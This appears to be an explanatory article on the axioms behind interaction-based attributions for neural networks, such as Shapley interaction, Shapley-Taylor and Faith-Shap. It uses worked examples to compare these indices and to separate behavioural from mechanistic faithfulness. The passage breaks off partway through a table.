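# Which axioms make an interaction-based attribution faithful to a neural network

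## What an interaction score is, and two meanings of "faithful"

An interaction-based attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving scores to groups of input features as well as to single features. The features might be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the entries on a loan application. Plain feature attribution, the more familiar kind, gives each feature one number, so it has trouble with features that matter jointly. For example, a sentiment classifier may return a score near zero for "not", a high score for "good" and a low score for "not good". The low score comes from the two words together, and a list with one number per word has no entry for their joint effect.

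Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it. Researchers who explain neural networks treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. They also borrow the method of writing down axioms, conditions that any reasonable division should meet, and then proving that exactly one rule meets them. For single features, four such axioms determine one rule, the Shapley value. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that many rules meet the same four axioms once groups of features also receive scores. Researchers have therefore proposed further axioms, which lead to different rules. Proponents of several of these rules defend their scores as "faithful" to the model, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

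### From a model to a value function

To find out what a feature contributes, one would like to run the model without it, but most models can't run with a feature missing. An image classifier, for example, needs a number for every pixel. Anyone who wants to remove features must therefore first choose a convention for what removal means. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) bases its general account of explanation methods on this problem.

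A common way to remove a feature is to mask it, which means replacing its value with a fixed baseline value that stands for "no information". Suppose the input x has a set N of n features, and b is the baseline. For any subset S of N, the masked input keeps the original values of the features in S and uses the baseline values for the rest. The model's output on this masked input is a number, v(S), and v is called the value function. v(N) is the output on the intact input, and v(∅) is the output with every feature masked. Computing v for every subset takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, or 1,024 runs for ten features.

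The output has to be a single number, so the researcher must also decide which aspect of the model's behaviour to track. For a classifier, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) suggests the raw score of the target class or its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. The paper keeps the number of subsets manageable by using coarse features: ten patches of an image, ten words or phrases of a prompt, or nine regions of a three-dimensional point cloud.

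Conventions vary. In one experiment in *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in long inputs, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a version of the trolley problem and hid words by replacing them with an "unknown" token. Their v was the log-probability of the answer "True" minus that of "False". For a picture, they blurred cells of a six-by-eight grid, which gives 48 features and about 281 trillion subsets, far too many to run. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) reports measurements on six language models that classify the sentiment of twelve-word sentences, and it deletes the hidden words. Twelve words have 4,096 subsets, few enough to run them all.

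Replacing a word with an "unknown" token, replacing it with a padding token, and deleting it will generally produce three different value functions for the same model and sentence. The mathematics that follows takes the value function v as given, so an interaction score describes v directly and the network only through v.

### From a value function to a score

Take two features, i and j, and some set T of other features that are already visible. Revealing i changes the output by v(T∪{i}) − v(T). If j is visible too, revealing i changes it by v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{j}). When i and j have nothing to do with each other, these two changes are equal. The gap between them is the discrete derivative of the pair:

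Δ₍ᵢⱼ₎v(T) = v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T).

The formula measures how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduces pairwise interaction the same way. The formula is symmetric, so it also measures how much the presence of i changes the contribution of j.

Larger groups need no new idea. For three features, ask how much the pair's discrete derivative changes when the third feature becomes visible, and subtract accordingly. Continuing in this way gives, for any group S and any context T that shares no feature with it,

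Δ_S v(T) = Σ over L⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T∪L),

where |S| is the number of features in S. The sign alternates with the size of L: plus for the whole group, minus for the groups that lack one feature, plus for those that lack two.

This still leaves many numbers per group, one for each context. In a twelve-word sentence a single pair of words has 1,024 contexts and so 1,024 discrete derivatives. An interaction index is a rule that settles on one score for each group, up to a chosen maximum size. Some indices average the derivatives over all contexts, with weights that depend on the axioms behind them. The simplest choice is to take the empty context, where everything outside the group stays masked. The result is the Harsanyi dividend, also called the Möbius coefficient:

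I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T).

Here T runs over the subsets of S. The number of features in S is the order of the interaction. Equivalently, I(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets of S.

Suppose a sentiment model returns the following outputs for the phrase "not good", with positive numbers for praise.

| Visible words | Output v | Harsanyi dividend |
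|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| not, good | −1 | −1.8 |

The pair's dividend is −1 − (−0.2) − 1 + 0 = −1.8. On its own, "good" raises the output by 1. Adding it to "not" lowers the output from −0.2 to −1, a change of −0.8, which is 1.8 less than the effect of "good" alone. The three non-zero dividends add up to −1, the output for the full phrase. The pair's dividend is lower than any of the model's outputs. A dividend is a correction to the output one would expect from the smaller groups, not the model's output for the pair.

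### What the model does, and how it does it

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the definition that later authors usually cite, that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They trace the term to 1985, and their immediate aim was to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worried that a persuasive but wrong account of, for example, why a model expects a defendant to reoffend could leave a judge worse off than no account at all.

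Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of a model's reasoning process and no standard way to compare two of them. They found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on unstated assumptions. One of these, which they named the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, researchers can check an explanation using outputs alone.

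The "not good" example shows the problem with taking a dividend to describe a step of the computation. One program could start from zero, add 1 if the phrase contains "good", subtract 0.2 if it contains "not", and subtract a further 1.8 if it contains both. Another could look up the answer in a table with four entries. The two programs agree on every masked version of the phrase, so they have the same value function and the same dividends. The dividend of −1.8 is a step in the first program but appears nowhere in the second, and the outputs can't be used to tell the two apart.

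Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, while mechanistic faithfulness is agreement with the intermediate steps by which the network computes those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction and call the mechanistic kind "explanatory faithfulness". Under their formal definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it prescribes at each layer (the numbers the layer passes forward) closely match the model's own over a given distribution of data. Matching the model's outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt this definition and add that bounding only the error in input-output behaviour guarantees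 only behavioural faithfulness.

The phrase "mechanistic faithfulness" appears in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short informal note by Chris Olah (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The note compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in order and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. Its worked example is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using one unit for the positive side and one for the negative. Olah trained a transcoder, a substitute network that learns to predict the layer's output while keeping few of its own units active. On varied data, the transcoder learned the layer's units. But when Olah made one data point recur in 5% of the training examples, the transcoder developed a unit that responded to that whole point and reproduced it, which no unit in the original layer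 does.

Olah presents this result as preliminary, and a toy layer is very different from a language model. The spurious unit appeared only with both the repetition and the pressure towards few active units, which favours one unit for the whole point over three for its parts. Researchers in one programme on interaction scores also prefer explanations with few active parts. The parallel is loose, because a transcoder is trained and a dividend is calculated, but it is reason enough not to treat an explanation's brevity as evidence that it describes the network's mechanism.

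In the interaction literature, "faithful" usually has the behavioural sense. For Tsai and colleagues, scores are faithful to the value function v when, for every subset of features, the scores inside it add up to approximately v of that subset. Zhang and colleagues split faithfulness into fidelity, meaning a match with the network's outputs on all masked versions of the input, and conciseness, meaning that few interactions suffice. They distinguish their work from the study of individual neurons and circuits, and say that the whole network encodes the interactions. But they also conclude that the interactions can be regarded as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). That sounds like a claim about how the network works, but fidelity and conciseness concern only its outputs and how briefly they can be described.

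### Criteria that disagree with one another

Choosing the behavioural sense does not settle what to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published criteria as instances of one formula, the faithfulness functional. The criteria apply to explanations that score single features or select a few of them. The formula has three parts: a choice of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model; an assessment rule, which grades the model's response to each one; and an aggregation rule, usually an average, which turns the grades into one number.

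Three of the criteria show how much the results of these choices can differ. Infidelity is the average squared error when the feature scores are used to predict how the output changes under perturbations of the input. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the features that the explanation ranks highest are kept. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when those same features are removed. A good explanation has low infidelity, low sufficiency loss and high comprehensiveness loss.

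Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features whose output on the full input is 20. Hiding the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations of that output. For the last two criteria, they used the top two features of each explanation.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
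|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The one that predicts every single-feature change perfectly does worst on the other two. Keeping only its top two features gives an output of just 1, and hiding them leaves an output of 6, more than with either of the other explanations.

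Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree because of interactions between features, which we can see by writing both in terms of Harsanyi dividends. If R is the set of selected features and both tests use the same masking convention, sufficiency improves as the total dividend of the groups wholly inside R grows, and comprehensiveness improves as the total dividend of the groups wholly outside R shrinks. When no group with a nonzero dividend contains features from both inside and outside R, the two totals have a fixed sum, so the criteria always agree. When such groups exist, a selection can do well on one test and badly on the other, so research on interactions cannot assume that the two tests will agree.

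The same authors give a higher-stakes example. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that entry is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice is faithful as a statement about shares of responsibility, but not as advice about what to fix.

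Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the use of the explanation has to supply what is missing. That seems right for the criteria they studied. It does not apply to the mechanistic sense, and they do not say it does. Their functional uses only the model's outputs at the original input and at the comparison inputs, so it cannot test the model's internal computation, however its three parts are specified. They mention agreement with internal computation as a rival conception of faithfulness. Their own opening definition shows how easily the word shifts between the two senses, since it refers to accurately representing the model's "behavior" but cites Jacovi and Goldberg, who had written about the model's reasoning process.

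This matters for axioms because an axiom is a condition on the rule that turns v into scores, and a uniqueness theorem shows only that one rule meets a given list of conditions. Judging faithfulness also requires deciding which comparisons count, how to grade them and how to combine the grades. The efficiency axiom, for example, requires all the scores together to add up to the full output minus the fully masked output. This guarantees exact agreement on the difference between v(N) and v(∅), but guarantees nothing about the other masked inputs, of which a ten-word prompt has 1,022. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that is as explicit as it needs to be. It calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance for error, and it adds that training must have prepared the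 model for the altered inputs.

Testing mechanistic faithfulness also requires details that an interaction score doesn't provide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition compares intermediate values layer by layer, but a list of dividends has no layers and specifies no intermediate values. Before anyone can test whether −1.8 for "not good" is mechanistically faithful, they must specify which quantity inside the network it is supposed to match, and on which inputs.

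There are therefore two questions to ask about any set of axioms. On which masked inputs, and how closely, do the axioms force the scores to agree with the model's outputs? And can any condition stated in terms of v alone also force the scores to agree with the steps that produced those outputs?

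## Axioms that single out one index: recursion, distribution and best fit

The best-known interaction indices all start from axioms that go back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing a game's earnings among its players. The table restates these axioms for groups of features. In it, φ(v, S) is the score an index gives group S, and k is the maximum order, meaning the largest number of features a scored group can have.

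| Axiom | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | u = αv + βw | φ(u, S) = αφ(v, S) + βφ(w, S) for every S |
| Symmetry | v(T∪{i}) = v(T∪{j}) for every T without i and j | φ(v, S∪{i}) = φ(v, S∪{j}) for every S without i and j |
| Dummy | v(T∪{i}) = v(T) for every T | φ(v, S) = 0 for every S that contains i |
| Efficiency | (always) | the scores of all non-empty groups up to order k add up to v(N) − v(∅) |

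Under linearity, if a model averages the outputs of two other models, its scores are the averages of theirs. Under symmetry, two features that have the same effect in every context get the same scores. Under dummy, every group containing a feature that never changes the output scores zero. A stronger version of dummy also covers a feature that adds the same amount in every context. That feature's score is the amount it adds, and every larger group containing it scores zero. Under efficiency, the scores add up to a fixed total.

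Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give an example of a scoring rule that the axioms exclude. Three players earn 8 together, and the first adds exactly 1 to any group. Suppose each player's score is the average earnings of the groups that include that player. The scores are then 4.25, 5 and 6, which violates efficiency because they sum to 15.25 rather than 8. The rule also violates the stronger version of dummy, because the first player scores 4.25 for a contribution of 1 and would score more if the second became more productive.

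### Enough for single features, too few for groups

For single features (k = 1), the proof that only the Shapley value meets the four axioms has two steps. The first breaks v into logical ANDs. For a group of features R, let u_R be 1 when every feature in R is visible and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this function a unanimity game. Every value function is a weighted sum of these ANDs, v = Σ I(R)·u_R, where the weights I(R) are the Harsanyi dividends. By linearity, the scores for the ANDs determine the scores for every v.

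The second step scores one AND. Features outside R never change its output, so they get 0 by dummy. Features inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. By efficiency the scores add up to 1. Each feature in R therefore gets 1/|R|, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(v, {i}) = Σ over R containing i of I(R)/|R|.

Each dividend is split equally among the members of its group. In the "not good" example, the pair's dividend of −1.8 splits into −0.9 for each word, so "not" gets −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1 and "good" gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Revealing the features in random orders and averaging the change each makes when it appears gives the same numbers.

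Now let pairs have scores as well, and take the AND of three features with k = 2. Dummy does not constrain the scores, because all three features matter. Symmetry gives the three single features the same score, a, and the three pairs the same score, b. Efficiency then requires 3a + 3b = 1, which is one equation in two unknowns. Scores of 1/3 for singles and 0 for pairs satisfy it, as do 0 and 1/3, or −1/6 and 1/2. In fact, the axioms allow any value of a, as long as b = 1/3 − a.

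Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, worked out how much linearity, dummy and symmetry settle by themselves. Any index that meets the three has the form

φ(v, S) = Σ over T⊆N\S of p(|S|, |T|)·Δ_S v(T),

where Δ_S v(T) is the discrete derivative of group S in context T. For a given number of features and a given maximum order, the weights p depend only on the sizes of S and T. What remains open is how much each size of context should count. Researchers have closed the gap in three ways.

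### Recursion

Roubens and Grabisch added the recursive axiom. For any group S of at least two features, and any feature j in it,

φ(v, S) = φ(v with j visible, S\{j}) − φ(v with j hidden, S\{j}).

Both value functions on the right involve only the other n − 1 features. The first keeps j visible throughout, so its value at T is v(T∪{j}) − v({j}), where subtracting v({j}) makes the value of the empty set zero. The second keeps j hidden, so its value at T is v(T). *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) states the axiom in words: the interaction of S is the interaction of the rest of S when j is present, minus the interaction of the rest of S when j is absent.

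Uniqueness follows almost at once. The four original axioms fix the single-feature scores, with efficiency applied to single features only. Recursion then produces pair scores from single scores, triple scores from pair scores, and so on upwards. The result is the Shapley interaction index:

φ(v, S) = Σ over T⊆N\S of [ |T|!·(n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ]·Δ_S v(T).

In terms of dividends it is simpler. Each group R that contains S passes on I(R)/(|R| − |S| + 1).

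For the AND of three features, the single scores are the Shapley values, 1/3 each. The score of the pair {1, 2} is feature 1's Shapley value when feature 2 is visible minus its value when feature 2 is hidden. With feature 2 visible, the function is an AND of features 1 and 3, so feature 1 gets 1/2; with feature 2 hidden, the output is always 0, so feature 1 gets 0. The pair therefore scores 1/2. The three single scores and three pair scores add up to 2.5, although the output is never more than 1.

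A second index comes from replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency. This axiom concerns what happens when someone merges two features i and j into one, so that they are always visible together or hidden together. The merged feature's score must equal the sum of the two original scores. For single features, linearity, dummy, symmetry and 2-efficiency give the Banzhaf value, a plain average of a feature's effect over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts. Adding recursion gives the Banzhaf interaction index:

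φ(v, S) = Σ over T⊆N\S of Δ_S v(T) / 2^(n−|S|).

In the AND of three features, revealing feature 1 changes the output in one context out of four, so a single feature scores 1/4. The pair {1, 2} has a discrete derivative of 1 when feature 3 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so it scores 1/2. Merging features 1 and 2 leaves an AND of two, where the merged feature scores 1/2, the sum of the two separate scores, as 2-efficiency requires. The Shapley value violates this axiom because it gives the merged feature 1/2 but the separate features 2/3 in total. 2-efficiency is attractive for explaining image models, where the division of the picture into patches is largely arbitrary. However, the three single-feature scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

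### Interaction distribution

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept efficiency for the full set of scores and dropped recursion. Their extra condition is the interaction distribution axiom. In an AND of the features in T, every proper subset of T that has fewer than k members must score 0:

φ(u_T, S) = 0 whenever S⊊T and |S| < k.

The purpose is to keep higher-order effects out of the lower-order scores. A single feature's score then reflects only the feature's effect on its own, and an effect that needs more than k features is assigned to groups of exactly k features.

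The uniqueness proof follows the pattern of the Shapley value and scores one AND at a time. Dummy gives 0 to every group with a member outside T. If T has fewer than k features, distribution removes its proper subsets as well, and efficiency gives T itself a score of 1. If T has k features or more, distribution removes every group smaller than k. The groups of exactly k features inside T then share the total of 1, equally by symmetry, so each gets 1/C(|T|, k), where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. Linearity extends the result to all value functions. The Shapley-Taylor index is therefore

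φ(v, S) = I(S) if |S| < k, and

φ(v, S) = (k/n)·Σ over T⊆N\S of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|) if |S| = k.

For the AND of three with k = 2, singles get 0 and pairs get 1/3, which add up to 1.

Random orderings help explain why the pair scores 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under the Shapley interaction index. Shapley-Taylor averages the derivative of {1, 2} over random orderings of the three features, evaluating it each time in the context of the features that come before both. The derivative equals 1 only if feature 3 comes first, which happens one time in three. The Shapley interaction index treats features 1 and 2 as a single unit in the ordering, so feature 3 comes before them half the time.

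### Best fit

Tsai and colleagues added no condition on how interactions pass between orders. They started from another property of the Shapley value: it is the solution of a weighted regression. Suppose someone wants single-feature scores that add up, over the visible features, to roughly v(S) for every S. With suitable weights on the masked inputs, the least-squares answer is the Shapley value. They extended the regression to groups by choosing the scores that minimise

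Σ over S⊆N of μ(S)·( v(S) − Σ over T⊆S with |T| ≤ k of φ(v, T) )².

The inner sum, which includes a constant for the empty group, is a polynomial of degree k in the variables that mark which features are visible. The scores are therefore the coefficients of the polynomial that best approximates v. The weight μ(S) sets how much an error on the masked input S counts, and an infinite weight requires an exact match. Tsai and colleagues allow infinite weights only for the intact input and the fully masked input, and they call any rule defined by such a fit a Faith-Interaction index.

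The axioms now act on the weights. Linearity holds for any choice of μ. Symmetry holds exactly when μ(S) depends only on the number of visible features. Efficiency holds exactly when μ(∅) and μ(N) are infinite. Dummy pins down the rest, and the one index left is Faith-Shap, with

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|) ) for 1 ≤ |S| ≤ n − 1.

If efficiency is replaced with a version of 2-efficiency that applies to the groups of the highest order, the only solution for three or more features is the Faith-Banzhaf index, which gives all masked inputs the same finite weight.

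The Faith-Shap scores for the AND of three take a few lines. The problem treats the three features alike and has one solution, so all singles get some a and all pairs some b. The fully masked output is 0, which sets the constant to 0, and the intact output is 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. For n = 3 the formula gives inputs with one visible feature and inputs with two the same weight. With one feature visible, the polynomial predicts a. With two visible, it predicts 2a + b, which equals a + 1/3. The true output is 0 in both cases, and there are three inputs of each kind, so the task is to minimise

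a² + (a + 1/3)².

The minimum is halfway between 0 and −1/3, at a = −1/6, and so b = 1/2.

Faith-Banzhaf leaves the constant free and imposes no exact constraints. Its scores are 1/8 for the constant, −1/4 for each single and 1/2 for each pair. The next table compares the predictions of the three indices whose scores are meant to add up to a set total.

| Visible features | True output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
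|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/8 |
| two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

Faith-Banzhaf is off by exactly 1/8 on each of the eight inputs, with alternating signs. The summed squared errors are 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf. Efficiency makes Faith-Shap exact on the two inputs where no features or all features are present, but its total error is slightly larger than Faith-Banzhaf's.

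For a general v, both faithful indices start from the dividend I(S) and correct it with the dividends of the groups too large to have scores of their own. With s = |S| and t = |T|, Faith-Shap is

φ(v, S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s)·[s/(k+s)]·C(k, s)·Σ over T⊋S with t > k of [ C(t−1, k) / C(t+k−1, k+s) ]·I(T),

and Faith-Banzhaf is

φ(v, S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s)·Σ over T⊋S with t > k of (1/2)^(t−s)·C(t−s−1, k−s)·I(T).

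When no dividend above order k differs from zero, the corrections vanish and the scores are simply the dividends.

### Five indices on one function

| Index | Condition that makes it unique | Single | Pair | Sum of scores, without constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | recursion, efficiency for singles | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | recursion, 2-efficiency | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
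| Shapley-Taylor | distribution, efficiency | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | best fit, efficiency | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | best fit, 2-efficiency | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

Most of these numbers can be derived from one function, D(x), which is the average discrete derivative of a group when each feature is visible with probability x, independently of the others. For a pair in the AND of three features, the derivative is 1 when the third feature is visible and 0 otherwise, so D(x) = x. The Shapley interaction index averages D evenly over all x from 0 to 1, which gives 1/2. The Banzhaf interaction index takes D at x = 1/2, which also gives 1/2. Shapley-Taylor weights x by 2(1 − x), so contexts in which few other features are visible count for more, and the average falls to 1/3. Faith-Shap weights x by 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to middle values of x, and the average is 1/2. Faith-Banzhaf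 has the same pair scores as the Banzhaf interaction index.

Four of the five indices agree on pairs here only because D is a straight line. For an AND of four features, D(x) = x², and the pair scores are 1/3 for Shapley interaction, 3/10 for Faith-Shap, 1/4 for both Banzhaf indices and 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor.

The single-feature scores of the two faithful indices are regression coefficients, not average effects of revealing a feature. In the AND of three, revealing a feature either leaves the output unchanged or raises it by 1, so its average effect can't be negative. Faith-Shap nevertheless gives each feature a score of −1/6, which is negative because the pair terms overshoot when two features are visible.

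### Which extra condition is natural?

Tsai and colleagues regard both recursion and distribution as "less natural" than the original axioms. They object that recursion exists to secure uniqueness and gives up efficiency to do so. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal also called recursion technical and "tailor-made" in their 2006 paper *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. They noted that once recursion is assumed, the other axioms are needed only for single features.

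But recursion is easy to interpret as a conditional effect. For a pair of features, it defines the interaction as the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other is held visible instead of hidden. In the "not good" example, the presence of one word changes the effect of the other by −1.8. A doctor would need this kind of quantity to know how much one drug alters the effect of another.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found a replacement for recursion that is easier to accept. They define a partnership as a group of features that have no effect on the output until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one feature, so its interaction score should equal the value it would get if it were merged into one feature. Under linearity, symmetry and a version of dummy for partnerships, this condition is equivalent to recursion. In the AND of three features, for example, features 1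 and 2 form a partnership. Merging them produces an AND of two features, where the merged feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley interaction index also gives the pair 1/2, but Shapley-Taylor gives it 1/3 and so breaks the condition.

That defence is limited, because a different condition on partnerships sounds about as reasonable. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a partnership's interaction must be a fixed multiple of any member's own score, and the multiple depends only on the partnership's size, the result is a different index, the chaining interaction index. It gives the same pair an interaction of 2/3.

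The sharper objection to the Shapley interaction index is that its pair scores can add up to too much. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that adds 1 for each of three features present, plus c when all three are. They would expect the three pairs to share c, as they do under Shapley-Taylor, which gives each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in all. In an AND of n features, its pair scores add up to n/2, which grows without limit while the output never exceeds 1. Gevaert and Saeys answer that the index was never meant to divide up a total. In a game, they argue, the players' shares already use up the earnings, so paying a pair again as a pair would make no sense. Interaction scores are extra information about which players work well together. Gevaert and Saeys add that in machine learning it can make sense to split a model's behaviour into separate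 effects of features and of groups, and then the scores should add up. That distinction seems right, since the inflated totals are a fault only if someone adds up the scores.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried to correct the totals by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. *n*-Shapley values, one of the indices reviewed in *SHAP-IQ* (2023), extend this kind of correction to higher orders. In the three-feature model, each single-feature score becomes 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its definition gives 1 − c/6.) With either formula the score is negative for large c, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a flaw because each feature contributes +1. Faith-Shap, which appeared later, gives the same scores for this model, 1 − c/6 for single features and c/2 for pairs, so anyone who rejects the earlier index for its negative scores has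 to reject Faith-Shap too.

Their other test case is a majority vote. With three features, the output is 1 if at least two are visible. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 0, which they find absurd for a function that is "all about interaction". The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects. When the third feature is hidden, the output is 1 only if features 1 and 2 are both visible, and the derivative is +1. When the third is visible, either one is enough, and the derivative is −1. Shapley-Taylor gives the first context twice the weight of the second, so each pair scores 1/3. Faith-Shap, like the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair 0, and it gives each single feature 1/3. Under Faith-Shap's weights, these scores are the best second-order approximation to the vote, with half the squared error of the Shapley-Taylor scores, but a reader would conclude from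 them that the features act independently.

Tsai and colleagues object to distribution because it makes a group's score below order k depend only on what the group does when everything else is hidden. Their example is a team of 11 people. Nobody earns anything alone, but any two or more of them together earn 1 per person, minus a penalty p for every pair, because two people sometimes fail to cooperate. Intuitively, each person is worth about 1 and each pair about −p. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, while Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if pairs helped. With p = 0.2, the full team earns exactly 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0.

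The example shows a real weakness, but it also suits Faith-Shap unusually well. For every team size except one person, the payoff is exactly a second-order polynomial, which is what Faith-Shap fits. Shapley-Taylor takes its scores for individuals from those one-person teams. A second example in the same paper, about a family that builds wind turbines, has the same exception. Shapley-Taylor does badly there too, giving pairs −0.29, while Faith-Shap gives them 0.07 and the authors expect a positive number.

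The distribution axiom makes scores more stable as k changes. Under Shapley-Taylor, a group's score stops changing once k exceeds the group's size, so a longer explanation refines a shorter one. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the scores of order k mix effects of that order with all higher-order effects, but argue that the mixing shrinks as k grows. Under Faith-Shap, every score can change whenever k does. For the AND of three features, for example, a single feature scores 1/3 for k = 1, −1/6 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. Tsai and colleagues present this dependence on k as a strength because the scores make the best use of the groups available. However, readers need to know k to interpret a Faith-Shap score.

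Best fit also adds a condition, which is effectively a fifth axiom. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency don't imply that the scores must come from a least-squares problem, since Shapley-Taylor satisfies all four and its scores don't come from one. The condition is attractive because it concerns how well the scores reproduce v and because the single-feature Shapley value already satisfies it. But Shapley values also measure a feature's average effect over random orderings, and starting from that property leads to a different generalisation.

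Tsai and colleagues also argued that regression needs fewer runs of the model. To estimate pair scores for 15-word film reviews to a fixed accuracy, Faith-Shap took 887 runs, against 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. That gap reflects the estimation methods of the time more than the axioms. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a tree-based substitute for v and calculate the interaction scores exactly from it, a method that handles the recursive indices efficiently. Their main benchmarks, on 54 datasets, use the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, they follow earlier work and use Faith-Banzhaf. Researchers thus still use both recursive and best-fit indices, depending on the task.

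Sentiment examples don't show which index is best either, because any of the five should detect effects as strong as the ones reported. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that Shapley-Taylor detects the negation in "won't be disappointed", with an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the output. Tsai and colleagues report that Faith-Shap gives "Never forgot" a joint score of 0.818, although each word is negative by itself.

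### What "faithful" means in Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap is called faithful because its scores fit v as closely as a polynomial of degree k can under the weights μ. With ten features, a masked input that shows one feature gets 70 times the weight of one that shows five. Tsai and colleagues derived that ratio from the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms, not from which inputs matter to a user. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masked inputs equally and gives different scores, which are just as faithful under those equal weights.

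The regression uses only v, so the fit describes behaviour rather than internal computation. For example, a program that looks for three words and returns 1 if it finds them all has no step that subtracts a sixth for each word, as the fit does.

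## Scoring every group of features at once

An index with a maximum order k has to assign the effects of larger groups to groups of at most k features, and the axioms conflict over which ones. For the AND of three features, with scores only for single features and pairs, interaction distribution leads to the Shapley-Taylor scores, which are 0 for each single feature and 1/3 for each pair. But recursion requires a pair's score to equal one feature's score when the other is visible minus its score when the other is hidden. Under distribution both of those scores are 0, so the pair would have to score 0 instead of 1/3.

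Adding a score for the triple removes the contradiction. The triple gets 1, every smaller group gets 0, and the total is still 1. Recursion also holds, because the pair {1, 2} scores 1 when feature 3 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the difference equals the triple's score.

### Seven axioms together

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove that, for every value function, the Harsanyi dividends of all 2ⁿ groups satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, recursion, interaction distribution and anonymity. Anonymity means that renaming the features renames the scores but doesn't change their values.

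The three-player game from Gevaert and Saeys, in which the first player adds exactly 1 to any group, is small enough to check by hand.

| Group | Earnings v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 0 |
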